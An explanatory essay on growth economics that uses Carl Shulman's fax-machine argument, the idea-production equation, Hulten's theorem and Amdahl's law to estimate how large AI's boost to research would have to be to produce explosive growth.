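# Why small productivity gains do not produce explosive growth, and how large AI's help to research would have to be

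## The fax machine argument and the terms it needs

Many products make people slightly better at their work, researchers included, and better research leads to better products. So almost any useful product forms some feedback loop with the research behind it. Yet no such loop has set off runaway growth in modern times. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) puts growth in income per person in the most advanced economies at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up. The fax machine argument comes from a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. In it Shulman, a researcher who then advised the funder Open Philanthropy on AI, argued that an AI that could set off runaway growth would differ from an ordinary product, such as a fax machine, in how much it helped research.

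Patel had asked when AI systems would start to speed up the development of better ones. People already claimed that programmers at OpenAI used Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types, so in some sense AI was already helping to build AI. Patel doubted that this help amounted to much and wanted to know when AI would be worth nearly as much as additional researchers. Shulman answered that "the quantitative magnitude of the help is absolutely central".

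Shulman's example of a small productivity gain was Xerox. A fax machine maybe makes people 0.1% more productive in office work, and 0.1% more effective research at Xerox and the firms that buy its machines will not produce explosive growth. Shulman gave the 0.1% as an illustration, adding "or something" and citing no measurement. Patel later used 0.5% just as loosely for an AI tool, and the argument works equally well with either number.

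Shulman's large case was AI that raises researchers' productivity by 50 or 100%, roughly the point where the machines contribute as much as the humans. He measured progress in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it, and supposed that software innovations double it every eight months. A 100% boost to productivity would cut that to four months. The better AI would then give a bigger boost, perhaps 200%. AI could do this without matching people at everything, by doing some research tasks very cheaply and in huge quantities, so that 10,000 people get the results of 20,000.

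Copilot's successors now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At Anthropic, their share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. These figures don't answer Shulman's question about the size of the productivity gain, which also depends on how much of researchers' time goes to writing code. If coding takes up a fifth of a researcher's week, a machine that does all of it frees that fifth, and the researcher gets at most 25% more done.

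### The argument as premises

Shulman made the point about fax machines in a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The gain is small. A fax machine makes office work about 0.1% more productive.
2. The gain reaches research only in part. Only some firms buy the machine, and their researchers spend much of their time on work that it leaves untouched.
3. The gain does not grow as the product improves. Once a document arrives in a minute, a machine that sends it in half a minute saves hardly any more of the working day.
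4. So the loop fades. Slightly better research yields a slightly better fax machine, which adds even less to research than the original machine did.

Shulman's assumption was more generous than premise 2, because he let the whole 0.1% reach research and limited only the set of firms. He did not state premise 3, but the contrast with AI, where the boost goes from 100% to 200%, implies it.

Premise 3 matters more than it seems to. Suppose a product's contribution to research started at 0.1% and doubled with every new generation. After ten doublings it would be about 102%, well inside the range that Shulman considered explosive. But a 50% gain that never grew would boost research only once. "Magnitude" therefore has to cover both how much a technology helps now and how much more it helps after each improvement.

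Small gains are still worth having, even if the argument is right. Shulman put the world's yearly wages at 50 to 70 trillion dollars. A tenth of a percent of that is 50 to 70 billion dollars a year, and even the office-work portion would pay for many engineers at Xerox. The argument is also consistent with the existence of a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips run better chip design tools, and they suggest that what may be new about AI is how much it contributes to its own next generation.

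### Productivity, levels and growth rates

Productivity is output per unit of input. If a fax machine lets ten clerks handle 1,001 orders a day instead of 1,000, their productivity rises by 0.1%. When economists discuss the productivity of a whole economy, they usually mean total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research productivity is how much technological progress a given research effort yields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of effective researchers times their research productivity, and finds research productivity falling sharply in every field it examines.

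A productivity gain can raise an economy's output once, which economists call a level effect, or raise its growth rate, which is a growth effect. Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and grows by 2% a year. A one-time gain that raises output to 100.1 leaves the economy 0.1% larger than it would otherwise have been, both this year and a century from now. The economy then reaches every future level of output about eighteen days earlier. If the gain instead raised the growth rate from 2% to 2.1%, the economy would be about 10% larger after a century, and the gap would still be widening.

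But a long series of level effects can look like steady growth. The blog Cold Takes quotes an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that population growth supplied only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth of recent decades. Level effects, such as more schooling and a larger share of people doing research, supplied nearly all the rest. Jones considers these sources temporary because neither schooling nor the research share can rise forever.

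### Exponential and explosive growth

An economy that grows by 2% every year grows exponentially. Its growth rate is constant, so each doubling takes the same time, 35 years. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) gives round figures of 20 to 30 years for a doubling at 3% growth and two or three years at 30%.

Explosive growth, in the strict sense, is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work through an extreme example. Technology doubles in the first period. At twice the level it grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half a period and the one after that a quarter. The total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds two periods, so the model's technology becomes infinite at the end of the second. Growth theorists call this a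 Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion the growth rate also rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. Real economies do not reach infinity, so a Type II result is best read as a sign that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

Other authors use a looser test based on how fast output grows. Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same threshold but measure growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a crash does not count.

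Growth can be explosive in one sense but not the other. Steady growth of 30% a year passes the looser test but is only exponential. Growth that rises from 2% to 2.1% to 2.3% is explosive in the strict sense as long as the rate keeps rising, though few people would notice for years. Shulman's argument depends on the strict sense, because it is about whether improvement makes further improvement faster.

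### Feedback loops and elasticities

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that most technologies arguably have one. They reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for cases where AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training. An AI company whose programmers use Copilot has a feedback loop, but whether AI progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs depends on how strongly each step in the loop affects the next.

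An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman said that a doubling of computing has historically brought maybe one-fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. That is an elasticity of about 0.2, so 1% more computing goes with about 0.2% more revenue, and a doubling goes with about 15% more. He attributed the low figure to how few of the economy's tasks computers could do.

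The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it. Suppose a 1% improvement in a research tool adds 0.5% to the research effort behind it, and each 1% of extra effort eventually improves the tool by 0.4%. The strength is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The first 1% improvement leads to further improvements of 0.2%, 0.04%, 0.008% and so on, and the total settles at 1.25%. If the strength were 1.2, the successive improvements would be 1%, 1.2%, 1.44% and would keep rising.

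The fax machine would be far from the threshold even without premise 3. If its benefit rose in proportion to its quality, a 1% better machine would add 1% of 0.1%, or 0.001%, to its users' productivity, an elasticity of 0.001. Even if each 1% increase in research effort made fax machines 1% better, the loop would have a strength of about one thousandth.

Several feedback loops can run at once, including economic ones in which higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

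### The equation for new ideas

To put diminishing returns into the calculation, economists use an equation that Jones introduced in 1995. He wrote it for the productivity of a whole economy, and researchers have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues it reads:

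Ȧ = L^λ A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. It might be the number of calculations that a dollar buys, or an economy's total factor productivity.
- **Ȧ** ("A-dot") is how much A rises per unit of time. Ȧ divided by A is technology's growth rate.
- **L** is research effort, in effective researchers. A hundred people whom a tool makes 1% more productive count as 101.
- **λ** (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to effort. With λ = 1, twice the researchers find twice as much. With λ = 0.5 they find only 41% more, because they duplicate each other's work or cannot split the problem among themselves. The literature calls this "stepping on toes".
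- **β** (beta) is how quickly further progress gets harder as the technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ A^(−β). If β is zero, A drops out and a fixed staff of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate indefinitely. If β is positive, the same staff produces slower and slower growth. Trammell and Korinek, who write φ for 1−β, cite an estimate for φ of about −2, which makes β about 3. At that value, with λ = 1, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate from a fixed staff to an eighth, so the staff must grow eightfold to keep the rate constant. If β were negative, growth would be explosive even with a fixed staff, because every advance would make the next proportional advance easier.

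One more quantity follows. For the growth rate to hold steady when β is positive, the rise in L^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), which happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. With λ = 1 and β = 3, r is one third, so research effort that grows by 6% a year supports technology growth of 2% a year. Likewise, a permanent 1% increase in the number of researchers eventually leaves technology r percent higher than it would have been. For the United States economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of about 0.32, which fits a β of 3. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives the corresponding general rule that long-run growth equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns, which is how much more than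 proportionally output rises when all inputs and ideas grow together.

A fax machine raises L once, by a small amount, and L then stays there however good fax machines become. In Shulman's AI case L depends on A, because better AI adds to the effective number of researchers. His move from eight months to four assumes that λ is 1, since halving the doubling time means doubling the growth rate, and a 100% boost to L does that only if λ is 1. With λ at 0.5, the same boost would give a doubling time of about 5.7 months. A 50% boost gives 5.3 months even with λ at 1. Four months is thus the favourable end of his range, and it holds when the boost arrives, before β has begun to slow growth. Whether a boost of 50 to 100% would be enough to keep the acceleration going depends on r and on how fast the boost itself grows.

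## How a gain in one industry reaches the rest of the economy and research

Shulman's 0.1% was a guess. Economists can estimate such numbers with a rule that uses only an industry's sales and the size of the economy. In *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, Hulten (1978) proved this rule for an economy with competitive markets. Similar reasoning applied to a laboratory's budget gives a rough estimate of how much a better tool adds to research.

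### Hulten's theorem

Take a small productivity gain in one industry. By Hulten's theorem, it raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the gain times the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces for final use. Over all industries:

growth of economy-wide productivity = sum of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (industry's productivity growth)

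American makers of computers and office equipment shipped $91.3 billion of goods in 1995, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (1998). The 2002 edition puts 1995 GDP at $7,400.5 billion, so the industry's shipments equaled about 1.2% of GDP. If every firm in the industry had got 10% more output from the same inputs, American productivity overall would have risen by about 0.12%.

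Fax machines alone were a far smaller business. *U.S. Consumer Electronics Sales and Forecasts by Product Category*, a table based on Consumer Electronics Association figures, puts American factory sales, including imports, at $242 million in 2003 and projects a fall to $111 million by 2007. These figures cover only the consumer electronics trade, at a time when fax machines were already in decline. But even if sales in 1995 had been twenty times the 2003 figure, they would have been only 0.07% of GDP, and a 10% productivity gain in making fax machines would have added about 0.007% to the economy's productivity.

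The weights are based on sales, which include the value of parts and materials that other industries made, so the weights for all industries add up to more than one. Suppose steelmakers sell $10 of steel, all of it to carmakers, who sell $30 of cars to households. GDP is $30, so the weights are one third for steel and one for cars. If both industries become 1% more productive, carmakers get 1% more steel, which adds a third of a percent to the number of cars, and they also make 1% more cars from any given inputs. Households end up with about 1.33% more cars. Hulten's point was that a gain in one industry increases the supplies of the next, an effect that is included when industries are weighted by sales but not when they are weighted by value added.

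For a small change, the theorem's result doesn't depend on how long supply chains are or how easily inputs can be replaced. An essay in the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021) explains that firms in a competitive economy have already put workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them in response to a small change gains almost nothing. That leaves only the direct effect on each customer, and the customer's spending on the product measures it.

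The theorem needs a correction for equipment because it holds the stock of capital fixed, whereas a more productive economy also builds more machines. In earlier work on American growth from 1948 to 1966, Hulten found that counting this extra capital raised productivity's share of growth from 34% to nearly 64%. *Dynamic Aggregate Effects of Sectoral Shocks* divides each industry's weight into an immediate effect and a later one that comes through investment. Productivity growth in construction, for example, precedes GDP growth by up to two years. Doubling the fax machine's 0.007% to allow for such effects would still leave it below 0.02%.

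### When sales shares mislead

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and can be badly wrong for large ones. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so they are equally important under the theorem. But losing half the country's electricity would surely do more damage than losing half of Walmart, because shoppers can go to other shops, while factories cannot replace electricity at short notice.

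Baqaee and Farhi show that the simple rule's error depends on how the industry's share of sales changes as the shock grows. When electricity runs short, its price and its share of spending rise sharply, so each further loss of supply reduces output more than the last. They calculate that the oil shocks of the 1970s cut world output by 0.61%, compared with the 0.23% that the simple rule gives.

Gains, by contrast, add less to total output than the industry's sales share would predict. When an input that works alongside others (a complement, in economists' language) becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than its use rises, so its share of spending shrinks and further improvement is worth less. Suppose the computer and office equipment industry had doubled its productivity in 1995, and the economy needed its products in fixed proportion to everything else. Half the industry's workers could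 have moved to other jobs, raising total output by about 0.6%. That is half the 1.2% found by multiplying the 100% gain by the industry's sales share.

When firms sell substitutes, one that improves can take customers from its rivals, so its share grows and the simple rule understates the gain. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry are usually substitutes, while industries as a whole tend to be complements. A better fax machine may therefore help Xerox a great deal but add little to the economy.

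The theorem also assumes that prices are close to costs. When firms charge large markups, what customers pay for an input no longer measures what it contributes, and moving workers between firms can by itself raise output. The EconomicDynamics Research Agenda essay reports an estimate that eliminating markups in the United States in 2015 would have raised productivity by about 20%, so the real economy does not closely match Hulten's assumptions.

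### What a laboratory spends its money on

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year, $5 million of it on equipment, and has chosen the mix that gets the most research for the money. The last dollar it spends on equipment must then buy as much extra research as the last dollar it spends on anything else. Otherwise it could get more research by moving a dollar from one to the other.

Suppose also that 1% more of everything yields 1% more research. The extra inputs cost $1 million, including $50,000 for equipment. Since every extra dollar buys the same amount of research, the equipment accounts for 5% of the gain. So 1% more equipment alone yields about 0.05% more research, which means that equipment's elasticity equals its share of spending. Economists call this result Shephard's lemma. If 1% more of everything yields less than 1% more research, as when λ is below one, every elasticity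 shrinks in proportion.

American businesses spent $680.8 billion of their own money on domestic research and development (R&D) in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. Grouping the survey's cost items gives the following shares:

| Type of cost | Billions of dollars | Share |
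|---|---|---|
| Pay, including stock and temporary staff | 450.1 | 66% |
| Equipment, buildings and other assets (purchases charged at once, leases and depreciation) | 46.2 | 7% |
| Materials and supplies | 36.9 | 5% |
| Contract research, collaborations and other services | 65.7 | 10% |
| Royalties and licence fees | 4.0 | 1% |
| All other costs | 77.9 | 11% |

If all the equipment and buildings in corporate research became 1% better at no extra cost, research output would rise by about 0.07%. The figure depends a little on the accounting. According to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, R&D costs include the depreciation of long-lived assets but not the money spent on buying them, which was $38 billion in 2023. Counting purchases instead of depreciation raises the share of equipment and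 buildings in R&D costs from about 7% to roughly 9%. The smallest firms are fairly similar. Among companies with one to nine employees in selected industries, the center's figures show that pay made up 56% of domestic R&D costs and equipment expensed immediately made up 2.4%, compared with 1.6% for such equipment in the larger survey.

Software spending is harder to measure. Companies recorded $2.7 billion of software bought for R&D as a long-lived asset, compared with $23.5 billion of machinery and equipment. Software subscriptions are not listed separately and are probably included in services and "other costs". Even if software made up all of the "other costs", its elasticity would be only about 0.11.

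These shares measure the value of slightly improving something a laboratory already buys. They can't measure the value of the first fax machine, because spending on fax machines was zero before it was invented. A laboratory may also spend very little on fax machines even though they save a good deal of staff time, which accounts for most of its spending. To estimate a tool's total contribution, it helps to look at the staff time it could save.

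### The ceiling on a faster task

Let a project take one year of a researcher's time, and let a fraction s of that year go on one task, such as sending and fetching documents. A tool makes the task k times faster. The task now takes s/k of a year, and everything else still takes 1−s. The whole project takes 1−s+s/k, so the number of projects that the researcher finishes per year rises by a factor of

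1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer designers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine.

Suppose document handling takes 0.2% of research time, or about five minutes in a forty-hour week. Doubling its speed raises output by 0.1%, which matches Shulman's number. The next doubling adds only 0.05%, and the one after that 0.025%. Even a fax machine that sent documents instantly, with no effort from anyone, would raise output by only 0.2% in total. This limit is the reason for the premise that a product's help stops growing as the product improves.

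The gain depends much more on the share of time than on the speed:

| Share of research time | Task twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| One third | 20% | 43% | 50% |
| One half | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 426% | 900% |

The table can also be used in reverse, to find how much of researchers' time a tool must cover in Shulman's large case. To raise their output by 50% through faster work alone, a technology has to take over at least a third of their working time, and to raise it by 100%, at least half. These minimums assume that the tool does its share of the work instantly. A tool that makes tasks ten times faster has to cover about 37% of research time for the 50% gain and 56% for the 100% gain.

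As in Hulten's theorem, the effect of a small improvement depends on a share: the elasticity of research output with respect to the tool's speed equals the task's current share of research time. For document handling, that share starts at 0.2%. Once the task is ten times faster, it takes only about 0.02% of the time, and a further 1% improvement raises research output by about a tenth as much as it did at the start. Similarly, if an industry's product is a complement to other products, its share of sales shrinks as the industry becomes more productive.

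### Human computers

The formula might set the ceiling too low, because it assumes that a researcher does each task as often as before. People do a task more often when it takes less time. Someone who can send a document in seconds will send more documents, and some of the extra ones will be useful.

Arithmetic is a good test because hardly anything else has become cheaper by so large a factor. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did calculations by hand. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman pointed out that machines now do the work of many millions of them for next to nothing. The world uses billions of times as much calculation as it did then, but it doesn't get billions of times the value that the human computers' wages once represented. Shulman's explanation was that additional arithmetic ran into diminishing returns while the other inputs it had to be combined with did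 not grow as quickly.

He contrasted this huge increase in one input, arithmetic, with a doubling of a country's population. Once investment has caught up, twice as many people can produce at least twice as much, because they supply more of every kind of work.

Census Bureau and Federal Reserve figures in the 1998 *Statistical Abstract* show a milder form of the same pattern. Between 1995 and 1997, American factories' output of computers and office equipment rose by 84% in volume, while the value of shipments rose by 22%, which implies that the price per unit of output fell by about a third. Two years in one industry are not much evidence, but the direction fits Shulman's low estimate of how much additional revenue comes from more computing.

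People may respond to a cheaper task by doing so much more of it that its share of total spending never falls, however cheap it becomes. Baqaee and Farhi identify this as the special case in which the simple rule, applied to logarithms, works for shocks of any size. Output then rises by a factor of k^s, which has no upper limit. If s is 0.2% and the task becomes a billion times cheaper, output rises by about 4%. To reach Shulman's 50%, the task would have to become about 10^88 times cheaper.

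So a small share is a severe limit even without a strict ceiling. A technology could overcome this limit by replacing other inputs and so taking a growing share of the work. Shulman expects AI to do this. As computers become able to do more of the economy's tasks, he expects the revenue gain from doubling computing to rise from a fifth of a doubling to a full doubling or more. That could still fail to happen if some necessary input stays scarce. For AI research itself, Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing power and data as possible scarce inputs.

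### Tools that change how research works

Timesheets can also understate what a tool is worth because some delays take up no working time. If two laboratories exchange drafts by post ten times during a two-year project, and each exchange holds the work up for half a week, the post accounts for five of the project's 104 weeks, even though handling it takes almost no working time. Sending the drafts by fax would let the project finish about 5% sooner. That is fifty times Shulman's figure, though it overstates the gain in output if the researchers had other work to do while they waited. In either case, a further improvement on fax would be worth almost nothing, because a delay of minutes doesn't hold anyone up.

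A larger objection is that people reorganise their work around a new tool. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) retells the standard example, electric motors. Motors became available to American factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. Early adopters replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The large gains came when owners redesigned the building around power they could deliver anywhere, which let them place machines freely and run assembly lines. Anyone who had estimated the value of electric motors from what factories spent on steam power would have missed most of it.

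Hybrid corn breeding was one research tool of this kind. The economist Zvi Griliches, who studied the spread of hybrid corn in the 1950s, described it as the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could use the technique to develop superior corn for one district after another. Nobody spent time on the technique before it existed, so a calculation based on time shares would have put its value at zero.

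How researchers spend their time today can understate how much a tool could eventually raise their output. The limit depends on the share of research the tool changes after people have had years to reorganise around it, and for a general-purpose technology that share can be much larger than people expect at first. But the tool must still change a large share of research to raise output by a lot. If fax machines led laboratories to reorganise 5% of their work, and made that 5% ten times faster, the laboratories' output would rise by less than 5%.

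A new method of inventing also mostly affects the fields where it applies, and some of those fields are small. In 2023, American companies spent $635.5 billion on R&D that they funded and carried out themselves in the United States, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Agricultural applications accounted for $8.2 billion of this, so a method that doubled the productivity of agricultural R&D would have been worth about as much as a 1.3% increase in the total. Biotechnology made up 18%. Software, including software inside other products, made up about 45%, although more than half of that estimate rests on adjustments for companies that did not respond to the survey. A tool that doubled the productivity of software R&D could therefore add the equivalent of almost half of these companies' total R&D.

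## What a one-time boost to research does to growth

Suppose a new tool makes every researcher 0.1% more productive overnight and then never improves. Technology immediately starts to grow slightly faster. Growth after that depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### The path after a single boost

Take an economy whose productivity grows by 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1. Research effort must then grow by 3.1% a year just to keep that pace. Now let a boost raise research productivity once by a fraction b, and let x be the ratio of technology with the boost to technology without it. The equation for new ideas gives

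growth with the boost = 1% × (1 + b) × x^(−β)

At first x equals 1, so growth jumps by the factor 1 + b. But technology is now ahead of its old path, so x rises above 1. Researchers have already found some of the ideas they would otherwise have found later, and the next ones are harder. The term x^(−β) shrinks until it cancels the boost, which happens when x^β = 1 + b. Growth is then back at 1%, and technology stays ahead of its old path by the factor

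final x = (1 + b)^(1/β)

In between, x^β rises from 1, and its gap to 1 + b shrinks at a rate of β times 1%, or 3.1% a year. After t years, x^β is exactly 1 + b − b·e^(−0.031t), so the gap halves about every 22 years.

| Years after the boost | Growth, b = 0.1% | Technology ahead by | Growth, b = 100% | Technology ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.001% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0007% | 0.009% | 1.58% | 8% |
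| 25 | 1.0005% | 0.017% | 1.30% | 15% |
| 50 | 1.0002% | 0.025% | 1.12% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.00005% | 0.031% | 1.02% | 24% |
| Eventually | 1% | 0.032% | 1% | 25% |

With the fax-sized boost, the economy eventually reaches each level of technology about twelve days sooner than it would have. Doubling every researcher's productivity brings each level forward by about 22 years. Even then, growth is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, whereas in an explosion it would keep speeding up. The extra growth from the larger boost also fades sooner, with half of it gone after 13 years, because technology gets ahead of its old path faster.

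These numbers depend less on λ than they seem to. Economists can mostly estimate only the ratio λ/β, because they observe how fast research effort and technology grew together. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply a β of about 1.55. Doubling the effective number of researchers would still eventually leave technology 25% higher, but growth would rise to 1.41% at first instead of 2%, and the extra growth would take about twice as long to fade.

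The calculation also leaves research effort on its old path, although a more productive economy can fund more research. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect by assuming that a fixed share of output pays for research. More efficient research raises output, which pays for further research, so the eventual gain in technology is larger. Long-run growth still returns to a pace that depends on population growth and the elasticities of research, though not always smoothly. If knowledge goes out of date and each advance makes the next much harder, the model can swing between periods of high and low innovation. But Le Van and colleagues describe the parameter values that produce the wilder swings as a theoretical stress test and did not fit them to data.

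### Where β = 3.1 comes from

The figure comes from Bloom and colleagues, who calculated research productivity by dividing growth by research effort. They measured effort as research spending divided by the cost of a skilled worker, so higher salaries alone don't count as more research. They applied the method to the whole American economy and to particular industries, products and firms, including computer chips, crops and medicine.

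Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay critical of their work, reports more of their results. Yields of major American crops rose by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

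If λ is 1, β equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is only 0.2. The crop figures imply a β of roughly 3 to 5 if yields grew steadily. For the whole economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use a return to research of 0.32 from the same study, which implies a β of about 3.1 (1 divided by 0.32).

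A one-time doubling of research productivity would eventually leave chips 32 times as dense as they would otherwise be, but crop yields only 14 to 26% higher. The fields differ much less when the gain is measured in time. Chips would be about ten years ahead of schedule, crops nine to fifteen years, and the economy 22 years. Chip technology improves so fast that ten years of progress is a 32-fold gain. A 0.1% boost to chip research would bring each new chip forward by about five days.

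The estimate of β already includes the help of past office tools. A fax machine that let the same researchers find more would have raised measured research productivity, but productivity fell despite photocopiers, fax machines and computers. Ideas must therefore have been getting harder to find even faster than β = 3.1 implies, so the true gain from one more tool is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

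### Have ideas really become harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer research productivity from growth, so anything else that slows growth makes research look less productive. If farmers stopped buying better seeds, for example, yields would stagnate even though plant breeders were as productive as ever. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, tried to avoid this problem by linking American firms' research spending to their patents.

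According to an essay in Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977. The data vary too much to establish that the ratio really rose, but they do not fit a steep fall. The number of breakthrough patents per research dollar tripled, where a breakthrough patent is one whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The essay concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding firms that innovate.

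Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, gives a somewhat different account in a working paper with Adam Ozimek. They report that firms still turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to, and that the drag comes from trends common to all firms. They suggest slower spread of ideas between firms, slower growth of the labour supply and regulation as possible causes, but they do not test these in the paper.

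Patents are an imperfect measure of progress, however, because a count does not show how much each invention raises productivity. Suppose each researcher produces a constant number of patents per year and each patent adds a fixed amount to the level of technology. This is the β = 1 case of the equation for new ideas. A fixed number of researchers then adds the same amount each year to a growing total, so the percentage growth rate falls even though patents per researcher stay constant.

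If Fort and colleagues are right that the drag comes from outside research, then 3.1 is too high, and a boost would fade more slowly than in the table, or perhaps not at all. But something else would still be holding growth down, and an increase of 0.1% of a low growth rate is very small.

### If β is zero

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate equals the number of researchers times their efficiency. Past discoveries make further percentage gains neither easier nor harder, so β is zero and the effect of a boost on growth never fades.

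A 0.1% boost then permanently raises growth from 1% to 1.001%. After a century the economy is about 0.1% more productive than it would have been, and a 1% lead takes about a thousand years. A 100% boost permanently raises growth to 2%, which after a century makes the economy almost 2.7 times as productive as it would have been. With β = 3.1, the same 100% boost never raises productivity by more than 25%. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference in Shulman's large case but very little in the fax machine's.

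In Romer's model, a one-time boost to research raises growth to a new constant rate, so it does not produce explosive growth either. Growth accelerates in this model only if research effort keeps increasing.

In practice, a small positive β would be hard to tell from exactly zero, which may seem a suspiciously convenient value. With β at 0.1 and growth of 1% a year, the effect of a small boost would take about 700 years to halve.

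### Which model fits

The main evidence against Romer's model is that research effort kept increasing but growth did not accelerate. Under that model, a 20-fold increase in effort should have raised growth 20-fold. In 1995 Jones responded with a model in which ideas get harder to find. In this type of model, called semi-endogenous, research drives growth, but long-run growth depends on how fast the population, and with it the number of researchers, can increase.

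Erdil and Besiroglu think this approach fits economic history fairly well. It can explain why economic growth sped up while better technology let populations grow, and why growth stopped speeding up once population growth slowed. They acknowledge that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get.

Other economists kept Romer's idea that research incentives can permanently change growth, but offered a different explanation for why more researchers had not brought faster growth. In *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) and the models that followed it, a larger population develops more kinds of products. Twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, so each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. The extra variety makes people better off but doesn't speed up growth.

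Bloom and colleagues' data on individual products seemed to rule this out, because in their cases a constant number of researchers per product did not produce constant improvement. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, reply that each product line has diminishing returns and can run out of improvements, but the economy need not run out because new lines keep arriving. Film cameras, for example, improved for decades, from simple box cameras to single-lens reflex models. When little was left to improve, the digital camera made room for further progress in sensors and software.

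The reply depends on Aghion and colleagues' assumption that a new product's initial quality is a fixed fraction of the current average. If every new product started at the same absolute quality instead, the gains from improving old products would be lost when those products disappeared, and the model would become semi-endogenous again. To support the assumption, they cite evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than older ones did, and that about three quarters of American productivity growth from 2003 to 2013 came from firms improving existing products.

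When fitted to American data, their model gives economic growth of 2% a year. If population growth fell from 1% to zero, economic growth would fall only to 1.78%, whereas in Jones's model it would eventually stop unless something else kept research effort rising. In their model, subsidising 10% of the cost of improving products would permanently add almost half a percentage point to growth. These figures are meant as illustrations.

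In their growth formula, growth depends on the ratio between the cost of inventing a new product and the cost of improving an existing one. A fax machine that makes both kinds of work 0.1% cheaper does not change that ratio. More firms enter, each product line gets slightly fewer people, and long-run growth stays at 2%. Only a tool that helps improvement more than invention raises growth permanently. If it made product developers 0.1% more productive and did nothing for inventors, growth would rise from 2% to about 2.004%. If the model still held that far from the data, doubling the developers' productivity would raise growth to roughly 6.4%, and it would then stay constant.

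Philip Trammell, who wrote the survey of growth models with Korinek, agrees that Bloom and colleagues did not settle the matter. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, he writes that rising difficulty probably explains most, though not all, of the long fall in progress per unit of research. He doubts models in Young's tradition because of what they imply for policy. If growth has stayed constant only because researchers spread themselves over more and more products, concentrating them on fewer products should make growth accelerate. Taken literally, almost all of these models imply that an economy could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. Any government, or even a large firm, could have tried something similar, and it seems unlikely that everyone missed so large an opportunity.

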